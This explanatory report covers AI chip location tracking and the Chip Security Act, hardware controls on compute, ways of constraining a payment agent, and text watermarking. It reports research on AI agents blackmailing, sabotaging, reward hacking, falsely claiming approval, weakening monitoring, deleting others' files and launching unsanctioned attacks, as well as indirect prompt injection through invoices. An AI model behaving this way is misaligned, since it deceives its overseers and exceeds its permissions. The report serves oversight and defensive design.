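A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The cloud company is responsible for finding out who rents the chip and for what. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, which particularly affect companies operating in Malaysia and Singapore.

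### How CSET compared the methods

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five families of methods in CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner in October 2026:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which uses satellites, the networks around the chip, or pings

The CSET researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some were also weak on accuracy or verifiability. An owner with something to hide could defeat some of them, for example by staging a video. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

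They then compared the two qualifying methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This is good evidence that pings are better value for money, since the result held under so many different assumptions, but pings could still miss most smuggled chips.

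Feldgoise also said that pings have "serious limitations". CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A difference of 32 km changes the round-trip time by only about a fifth of a millisecond. At that accuracy, pings can distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but may not distinguish it from one in the nearest Malaysian data centres across the strait. They also cannot show that a buyer has resold its chips to another company in the same city.

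CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and to raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET sees physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up the leads. Unlike a server, an inspector can look for a missing chip and ask who is using the ones that remain.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

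The bill that would make location checks compulsory has changed a lot since senators introduced it in May 2025. The original text, published by the US Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a longer and more flexible version as an addition to the annual defence bill. Under that version, exporters would have to secure each chip with a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted it to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be any of the following:

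- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's premises
- periodic statements from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another approved body that all the chips are accounted for, provided it keeps secure control of them
- pings from a trusted server
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds convincing enough

The department would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a register of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Officials would need the register as much as the pings, because a chip's location is of little use unless they know where the chip is supposed to be.

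| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days after the Act becomes law | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | Commerce issues final rules, and chips must have a mechanism before export |
| 2 years, then every year for three years | Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after each assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

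If Commerce took all the time allowed, a stronger mechanism identified in the first assessment would become mandatory four years after the Act, and one identified in the last assessment would become mandatory seven years after it.

The June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area) or location checks that need new hardware, but it does not clearly forbid Commerce from requiring them. The rules would cover only data-centre chips outside the United States. Commerce could also waive the rules, for example if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and Commerce's other powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with detailed figures.

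*Should We Track AI Chips?* uses the term "location verification" for the bill's whole purpose, but the bill's list of options lets Commerce approve a scheme in which no chip sends a signal. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the audits in particular. The bill calls them "periodic", and an owner who knows when the auditors will come can first move smuggled chips out or borrow chips to fill the gaps. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, suggests random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Commerce could write this into its rules without a change to the bill.

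The Act has moved through Congress as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the package, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to Faisal, the package needed one last approval, from Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on 3 December. Five days later the House's defence bill included all three measures, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

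One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would address part of what location checks miss by targeting Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. It would also block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### The dispute over tracking

One supporter, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to find out where chips go after the first export. Supporters also argue that each smuggled chip matters because China cannot easily replace it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites an estimate that American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

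IAPS also argues that if companies could show where their chips are, the United States would have less need for export bans and licences that cover whole countries. This argument should appeal to chip makers. Similarly, the June text of the Act calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that the necessary technology already exists, though GeoComply sells location verification and would gain from the law.

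The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives apparently disagreed in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

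Nvidia's own product is better evidence that tracking is feasible. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. It has not said when the requirement will start. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and judges their location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is still fair to call the software untested against smugglers, because most of the customers who run it have no reason to evade it.

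The mechanism could create a new security weakness, a risk that the June text directs Commerce to analyse. Every exported chip would have to accept messages from an outside server, and a flaw in the software that handles them could affect chips worldwide. The register would also interest spies, since it would show where a country keeps its computing power. The severity of the weakness depends on what the outside server can make the chip do. A function that only signs a number gives an attacker little to exploit, and IAPS stresses that it would let owners prove a location without opening their systems to general surveillance. A function that can slow the chip down or switch it off would be a much more attractive target. The June text does not rule out either function, but it directs Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms.

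Some critics doubt that AI governance should concentrate on chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", because better algorithms reduce the need for advanced chips and the grey market grows faster than the agencies that police it. This is a good argument against relying on location checks alone, but a weaker one against having them, because part of the problem is poor enforcement, which the checks are meant to improve. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls inside chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Location checks clearly cannot, because a chip keeps working after it fails one, and an official still has to find the person who moved it.

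### Measuring use without changing the chip

Some researchers want hardware to reveal what its owner is doing, or to stop it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 such mechanisms by whether they monitor the use of computing power, verify a claim about it, or enforce a limit. Each gets one of four grades:

- currently deployable: working prototypes or products exist
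- near-term: engineers still have work to do, but no basic research
- requires R&D: plausible, but without working prototypes
- speculative: an idea with no clear way to build it

The monitoring mechanisms show how readiness falls as the task gets harder.

| Mechanism | Ansari's grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Miss computers that companies own themselves |
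| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Currently deployable if the cloud company cooperates, otherwise near-term | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Checks on cloud customers' identity | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
| Monitoring a site's electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
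| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

The first four need no change to the chip. The identity checks address the gap that location leaves. A cloud company could count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise an alert as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer can avoid the alert by renting from several companies, unless those companies share their totals.

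Recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but most of its alerts could still be false if training is rare. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 950 training jobs and 4,950 others, so about five out of six alerts would be false. The 95% figure also comes from a setting in which nobody was trying to hide training.

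Electricity use can reveal a large data centre even if its chips never respond to a ping, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared one. But a site that runs climate simulations also uses a lot of power around the clock. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would wrongly flag other work as AI training, so a regulator should not penalise a site on that evidence alone.

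### Meters and licences inside the chip

A meter inside each chip would count the operations the chip performs, which would let a regulator check the training compute that developers currently report themselves. However, one chip's total is not enough to identify a large training run. At 40% of full speed, an H100 does about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 of them for about 97 days. Each would do only 3.3 × 10^21 operations, and a chip that spent the same time answering customers' questions could record the same number. The meters would also have to show which chips had worked together, and avoid counting the same work twice.

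A licence goes further by making the chip depend on regular permission. In the design that Ansari attributes to Petrie, small security circuits inside the chip work roughly as follows:

1. The circuit generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs the number, which authorises a certain amount of use.
3. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into the chip and adds to its allowance.
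4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks the chip's essential functions until a new licence arrives.

The random number stops an owner from using the same licence twice. A smuggler can keep using a disconnected chip that only reports its location, whereas a licensed chip would stop once its allowance ran out. But an honest hospital's chips would stop in the same way if the authority's computers failed, and a thief who stole the authority's signing key could license any number of smuggled chips. Licences also give whoever issues them the power to stop other people's computers, including those of foreign governments.

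Ansari compares three ways to build the meter or licence into hardware:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip | An attacker has to defeat many of them | Each circuit is physically exposed |
| A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, which watches everything that goes in and out | One case is easier to protect | One successful attack defeats it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |
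| The performance counters that H100 chips already have | Cheapest, because the hardware exists | Firmware can reach them, and Nvidia designed them for finding faults, not for resisting cheats |

Petrie's circuits would take up little space on the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The hard part is making them difficult to bypass for someone who owns the chip and can examine it in a laboratory. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and the guarantee processor where the parties trust each other less.

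### Limits on how chips connect

A third proposal would leave each chip at full speed but restrict its links to other chips. For example, a chip could exchange data quickly only within a fixed group of chips, large enough for ordinary work but too small to train a frontier model. In a milder version that IAPS mentions, a chip whose location nobody can verify would have slower links until its owner explains.

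The delay can be long because chips that train a model together have to exchange adjustments to its parameters. Suppose two groups of chips each train a copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on different text and combine their adjustments after every step. At two bytes for each of the 405 billion parameters, each group has to send the other 810 gigabytes. This takes about 8 seconds at 100 gigabytes per second, but more than 13 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second.

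But if the two groups combined their adjustments only once every 100 steps, the slow connection would support as much training as the fast one did, though the model might be worse. Ansari lists such distributed training methods among the main threats to governing AI through computing power. A limit on connections would therefore need regular revision, which is difficult if the limit is built into a chip that somebody has already bought.

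### How long stronger mechanisms would take

Ansari finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are also the least mature. These include on-chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware, such as licences. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another 4 years to come into use. If the work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

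Until then, developers could go on using older chips without these mechanisms. The delay also matters because the mechanisms depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. If China or anyone else builds a competitive supply in the meantime, buyers will be able to choose chips without meters.

Ansari argues that designers should aim for a chip that shows when somebody has tampered with it. This is more realistic than waiting for a chip that nobody can tamper with, since a government with a good laboratory could probably open any of them. International nuclear inspectors put seals on equipment for the same purpose. The seals don't prevent anyone from taking the material, but inspectors can tell from a broken seal that something is wrong, provided they are allowed in to look.

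## Building the rule into the AI system

A chip can count operations or stop working, but it cannot detect whether the agent running on it is paying a real supplier or a fraudster. Rules about an agent's conduct therefore have to be built into the AI system. A developer can train the model to follow a rule, or a company using the model can limit what the surrounding software lets it do.

A company might use an AI agent to handle its payments. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with the company's orders and pays them through the bank. A manager must approve any payment above €10,000.

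### Training the model to follow the rule

After pretraining, a model can continue a text about invoices, but it has no settled habit of obeying anyone. The developer instils the habit roughly as follows:

1. People, or another model, write example conversations in which an assistant follows its instructions well. In one of them, the assistant receives a large invoice and asks a manager before paying.
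2. A training program adjusts the weights to make answers like these more likely.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model practises whole tasks, and paying without approval should earn a low score.
4. Testers try the model on situations that the training did not include.

The company can put the €10,000 figure in the instructions that the model reads before each job, rather than in the weights. It then relies on the model's training to follow instructions.

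This habit can cover cases that nobody listed. Suppose a supplier splits an €18,000 bill into two invoices of €9,000. Software that checks each payment separately would pass both, but a well-trained model might detect that they are for the same delivery and refer them to the manager anyway. Training is therefore attractive for rules too open-ended to write as code, provided the habit carries over to new situations.

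Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
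| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations looked least like the test, since the model talked to a user but took no actions. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

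Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also generalized, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Other habits did not carry over. The safety training for the Claude 4 models was mostly chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when they had tools. Anthropic then trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. Afterwards it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A good score on a known test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a company's payments.

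Even an agent's name can affect its behavior. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies often name their agents, so they should test each agent with the name and instructions it will have when deployed.

Seven months later Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, gave a gloomier general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was judging from experience, whereas Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments, but their conclusions are compatible. The experiments show that some training carries over on the tests the researchers chose. They do not let a developer predict which training will do so, and Kutasov and colleagues do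 not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

Inspecting the training examples would not be enough to establish a model's values either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications, which are texts that describe how a model should behave, and then gave both the same final alignment training. The models could end up with different values, which an auditor who saw only the final examples could not have predicted.

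Newer models don't always follow rules better, either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated cybersecurity tests and watched for attacks outside the permitted targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block them, so the tests measured the model's own tendencies. A company that replaces the model behind its payment agent should test the agent again.

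### How often trained agents still cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its test counts an agent as cheating when it fools the scoring system, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

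If the chance of cheating in one run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, so the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. The table applies the same formula to five models. The rates for Astra and Gemini 4 Neon come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others come from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

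| Model | Cheating rate per run | At least one case in 10 runs | At least one case in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance, but the individual scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If each of the 25 scenarios was run five times, Astra's 0.8% would be one case in 125 runs, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

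Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents cheat and did not sample them from ordinary work, so the 55% is also not a forecast for the next 100 invoices. Most invoices give an agent nothing to gain by cheating, but a company's own system may contain temptations that no tester thought of.

In real use, the rate depends heavily on the setting. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to look for misconduct in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection, agents severely misrepresented their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. A company could run the same kind of check on its payment agent's records, and would learn more from it than from a public ranking.

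Runs may also not be independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents in which agents copied cheating from one another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most agents copied a cheat even when the shared record labelled it as rejected.

Suppose the payment agent keeps notes that later runs read, and one run records a way to bypass the approval step. Later runs may then use it too, so a company could go months without a bypass and then have dozens in a week. To prevent this, the company should delete the method from the notes, because marking it as forbidden may not be enough.

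### Limiting what the agent can do

The company can also assume that the agent will sometimes break the rule, and arrange the software so that a bad decision does not become a payment. The model then never holds the bank password. It can only ask a separate program, which works like a gate:

1. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "pay €12,400 to supplier 381 for invoice 7719".
2. The gate checks that the request comes from this agent and that the agent has permission to make payments.
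3. It checks that the supplier is on the company's list, that nobody has paid the invoice already and that the amount matches the order.
4. Because the amount is above €10,000, the gate holds the request and shows it to a manager, with the invoice and the order.
5. If the manager approves, the gate sends the payment using a password that the model cannot read.
6. The gate records the request, the decision and the manager's name.

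The rule no longer depends on how the model tends to behave. Even a model that cheats in most of its runs cannot send €12,400 without the manager's approval, unless it finds another way to access the money. Each control still has weaknesses.

| Control | In the payment system | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can pay suppliers but cannot add one or change its bank details | An employee adds a false supplier |
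| Spending limit | The agent can pay at most €50,000 a day without approval | Wrong payments stay below the limit |
| Required approval | A manager decides on every payment above €10,000 | The manager approves without reading |
| Agent identity | Each request carries a digital signature that belongs to this agent | Somebody steals the signing key |
| Log | The gate records every request and decision | Nobody reads the record |

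A spending limit lets the company calculate its worst loss. If the limit is €50,000 a day and someone reviews the log every Friday, an agent that goes wrong on Monday morning can misdirect at most 5 × €50,000 = €250,000 without approval, whatever model it uses.

Approvals are harder to rely on. A manager who gets 200 requests a day and takes two minutes over each spends almost seven hours a day on them. Raising the threshold would leave fewer requests and more time for each, but more payments would go through without a person seeing them.

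The approval must also reach the gate directly from the manager. In some of the sessions that Zhang studied, coding agents falsely claimed to have approval, so the gate should ignore any claim by the payment agent that the manager agreed. The gate should also write the log, because an agent that oversteps may give a false account of what it did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping and deception.

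Outside limits matter especially for payments because strangers write the invoices, and an invoice can contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. In Gray Swan's tests of 15 such attacks, success rates ranged from 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 东方财富网 reports. The gate still checks the supplier, the order and the amount, regardless of any instructions hidden in the invoice.

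### Does every action need to pass a gate?

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that a gate is the only reliable way to govern what agents do, as opposed to what they say. McCann works at Mashin, a company that has built a system of this kind. The argument starts from two boundaries, one around everything the system can do and the other around everything its rules cover.

In most systems the two boundaries do not match. Suppose the company guards the payment tool but has no rule covering the agent's ability to edit the accounting database. The agent could change a supplier's bank details there, and the next properly approved payment would go to the wrong account. The company may also have a rule against issuing cheques, which the agent cannot do anyway. McCann calls such rules "theater" because they make the system look safer without preventing anything.

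Adding filters and monitors shrinks the gap but does not close it. If each of an agent's actions independently has a 1% chance of going unmonitored, the chance that at least one of 100 actions goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

McCann cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, as theoretical support. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to "never makes a forbidden payment" because some programs have this property and others don't. A gate avoids the problem because it examines one request at a time instead of the whole program, and it can easily check whether €12,400 is more than €10,000.

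The theorem supports a weaker claim than the title of McCann's paper, which says that governing by behaviour "fails structurally". The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but a filter that misses one bad payment in a million may be good enough for a company that makes a thousand payments a year. McCann accepts that layers of imperfect checks can make a system safe enough for many uses. He also classes any monitor that can block an action as a gate, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

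The remaining idea is sound and predates AI. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it complete mediation, meaning that a system should check every access to every object. McCann adds computer-checked proofs that a particular design achieves this for agents. The checks also add almost no delay. In a small trial on McCann's system, actions took 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it.

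But a gate that checks every action can still check for the wrong thing. McCann says plainly that a system with a bad policy will enforce the bad policy, and lists other things that the design leaves out:

- **Content.** The gate can allow the agent to email suppliers, but it does not judge whether an email is true.
- **Intent.** A payment to a real supplier looks the same whether the agent is settling a bill or rewarding the supplier for hiding a mistake.
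- **Groups of agents.** One agent may have permission to add suppliers and another to pay them. Each request passes, although together the agents could pay a supplier that does not exist.

Accountants prevent the same fraud among people by giving the two jobs to different employees. Dividing the jobs between two AI agents works less well if both run on the same model or, as Vaid's experiments suggest, read the same notes.

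McCann also concedes that companies cannot add such a gate to most existing agent software without redesigning it, because the code that decides what to do can also act directly. A company that buys a finished agent may therefore have to choose between the product it wants and complete control over the agent's actions. It can still put at least the payments behind a gate by keeping the bank password outside the agent.

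The gate works best for rules it can check from the request alone, such as limits on amounts, recipients and timing. It cannot check whether an invoice is genuine, because that depends on whether the goods arrived. For that, the company needs a model or person with good judgement. Suppose the agent makes a bad request in 0.8% of runs and the gate stops 95% of these. Bad payments then occur in 0.04% of runs, and the chance of at least one in 100 runs falls from 55% to about 4%. The gain would probably be smaller for deliberate fraud, because a good forgery gets past both the model and the gate.

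### Identity and records beyond one company

A company's gate protects that company, but the supplier and the bank that also deal with the agent cannot tell whether the gate exists. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe shared systems, outside the agents, that would let strangers deal with agents more safely. They compare these systems with the protocols that made internet commerce possible, such as the one that encrypts a connection to a shop's website.

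The infrastructure would have three functions. It would attribute actions by linking an agent to the person or company accountable for it. It would shape how agents interact, for instance by giving them channels separate from those people use. And it would help people detect and undo harmful actions.

In the payment example, each request to the bank could carry an identifier naming the company and a certificate that a person approves large payments. The bank could accept requests from agents only through a special channel, and hold each payment for an hour so the company could cancel it. If a payment went wrong, the supplier would know whom to contact.

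An identifier shows who is responsible for a payment, but not whether the payment is correct. It is of little use unless the company behind it is easy to find and able to pay for the damage. It also reduces privacy, because a bank or platform that sees the same identifier everywhere can follow everything the agent does. The usefulness of identifiers depends heavily on adoption. A bank that refuses agents without identifiers gives companies a strong reason to get them, but the first bank to do so may lose customers.

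### Agents that refuse illegal orders

So far the company has wanted its agent to follow the rules. Suppose instead that the owner tells the agent to pay a bribe and record it as a consultancy fee. The company's gate will not stop the payment, because the owner controls the gate and can approve anything it holds back.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse orders to break the law. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. Human employees sometimes refuse to commit crimes because of conscience or fear of prison. An agent without such restraints would be what the paper calls an "AI henchman", and an official or executive who had thousands of them would no longer need human accomplices.

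Earlier proposals to make computers obey the law mostly involved translating statutes into code, which fails for laws that leave room for judgement. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read and reason about laws as written. They propose training agents to comply with a broad set of existing laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and placing legal duties on the agents themselves. This need not give the agents rights, and the law already places duties on other entities that are not people, such as companies.

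Making an agent follow the law is difficult in practice. The agent knows only what its owner tells it, so a bribe with a convincing contract can look like a consultancy fee. Sarkar's experiment with financial advertisements showed how far a few reassuring sentences can mislead a model that judges compliance. Laws also conflict across borders, and an agent that refuses whenever it is unsure would be useless to honest companies. The proposal is most convincing for clear and serious crimes, where wrongly making a payment does much more harm than the delay caused by wrongly refusing one.

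It also depends entirely on training, and it is uncertain whether that training will carry over. A government could add an outside check by requiring evidence that an agent refuses illegal orders before any public agency uses it. This check would work only if the agency's head could not replace the agent with a more obedient one.

### When someone else holds the weights

Both ways of building in a rule are weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it and write the software around it, including any permissions, limits and logs. The developer also cannot cut off access for someone who misuses a downloaded copy.

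This is mainly a problem when whoever holds the model does not want the rule. It matters less for a company that wants to control its own agent. A gate works as well around an open-weight model as around any other, and the company may need it more. Faisal reports that the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks by repeatedly retraining a copy of a model to restore a harmful ability. They measured how well each attack worked and adjusted the original model to make it less effective. The resulting safeguards held against many of the attacks they tried. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that modest changes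 to the attack could defeat this kind of protection, so a safeguard that passes its designers' tests may still fail against other attacks.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the data before pretraining. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method does less to restrain an agent that can search for documents. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of what it had not read.

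A newer method tries to isolate knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses in separate modules of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a 2026 study of this method. A developer might give vetted biologists the full model and everyone else a restricted one. The method would help with open-weight models only if the developer could publish the model without those modules, and if the knowledge were hard to restore.

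None of this would do much to enforce the payment rule. Filtering can remove knowledge that few people have, but paying a false invoice takes no special knowledge, and a model that understands invoices well enough to pay them can also pay a false one. If the model's holder has removed the safeguards, somebody whose cooperation the holder needs has to enforce the rule. The bank can still set a limit on the account, ask for a second signature and delay an unusual transfer, whatever model sent the request.

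## Marking AI-generated content

A fake photograph goes straight to the people who see it, and the company whose model made it usually can't track it. Rules about AI output therefore rely on marking, which means attaching a sign of origin that stays with the picture, recording or text.

### Four goals and the marks they need

People want AI content marked for at least four reasons, and a mark that serves one of them may be useless for another.

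A company that wants to warn viewers needs a visible label, but even that may do little. Research by The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, found that small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared AI content. A full-screen label that hid the content until the viewer removed it reduced exposure, but no social media platform uses one.

Investigators need a mark that leads to an account if they are to trace a source, such as the person who made a faked nude image of a classmate. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding hidden information in the content that identifies the user. A developer could also give each customer a different secret key and later check which key matches the content. Either method could expose a whistleblower as easily as an abuser. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), companies should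 not process information about the creator when they mark content, so the mark that EU law requires is not meant for tracing.

To prove that a photograph is real, somebody has to mark the photograph itself. Marking AI images isn't enough, because an unmarked picture may come from a generator that doesn't mark its output.

Developers also want to keep AI text out of their training data, because models trained on the output of other models can get worse, a problem known as model collapse. To filter this text out, they need a mark that survives copying and that software can check across billions of pages, but it doesn't have to be visible to readers.

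### How a text watermark works

Text loses any attached record as soon as someone pastes it into an email, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. The simplest kind of watermark changes that last step:

1. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, splits the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest. The split looks random and changes with every token.
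2. The program slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens and then picks one as usual.
3. A detector with the same key reconstructs each split and counts how many tokens in a text came from the favoured part.
4. If the count is much higher than chance would produce, the text probably came from the model.

Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "grey" or "overcast", and the key selects "grey" for the increase. The probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 73%. But if the model gives "Mathematica" a 99% probability of coming next in the title of Newton's *Principia*, selecting an alternative raises its probability only from 1% to 2.7%. The watermark therefore builds up where several wordings are plausible and almost disappears where a fact or the rules of a programming language leave only one likely next token.

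The detector's evidence comes down to one number:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the favoured share of the vocabulary, and G is the number of favoured tokens the detector counted. Unmarked text should contain about gT favoured tokens. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation from that number.

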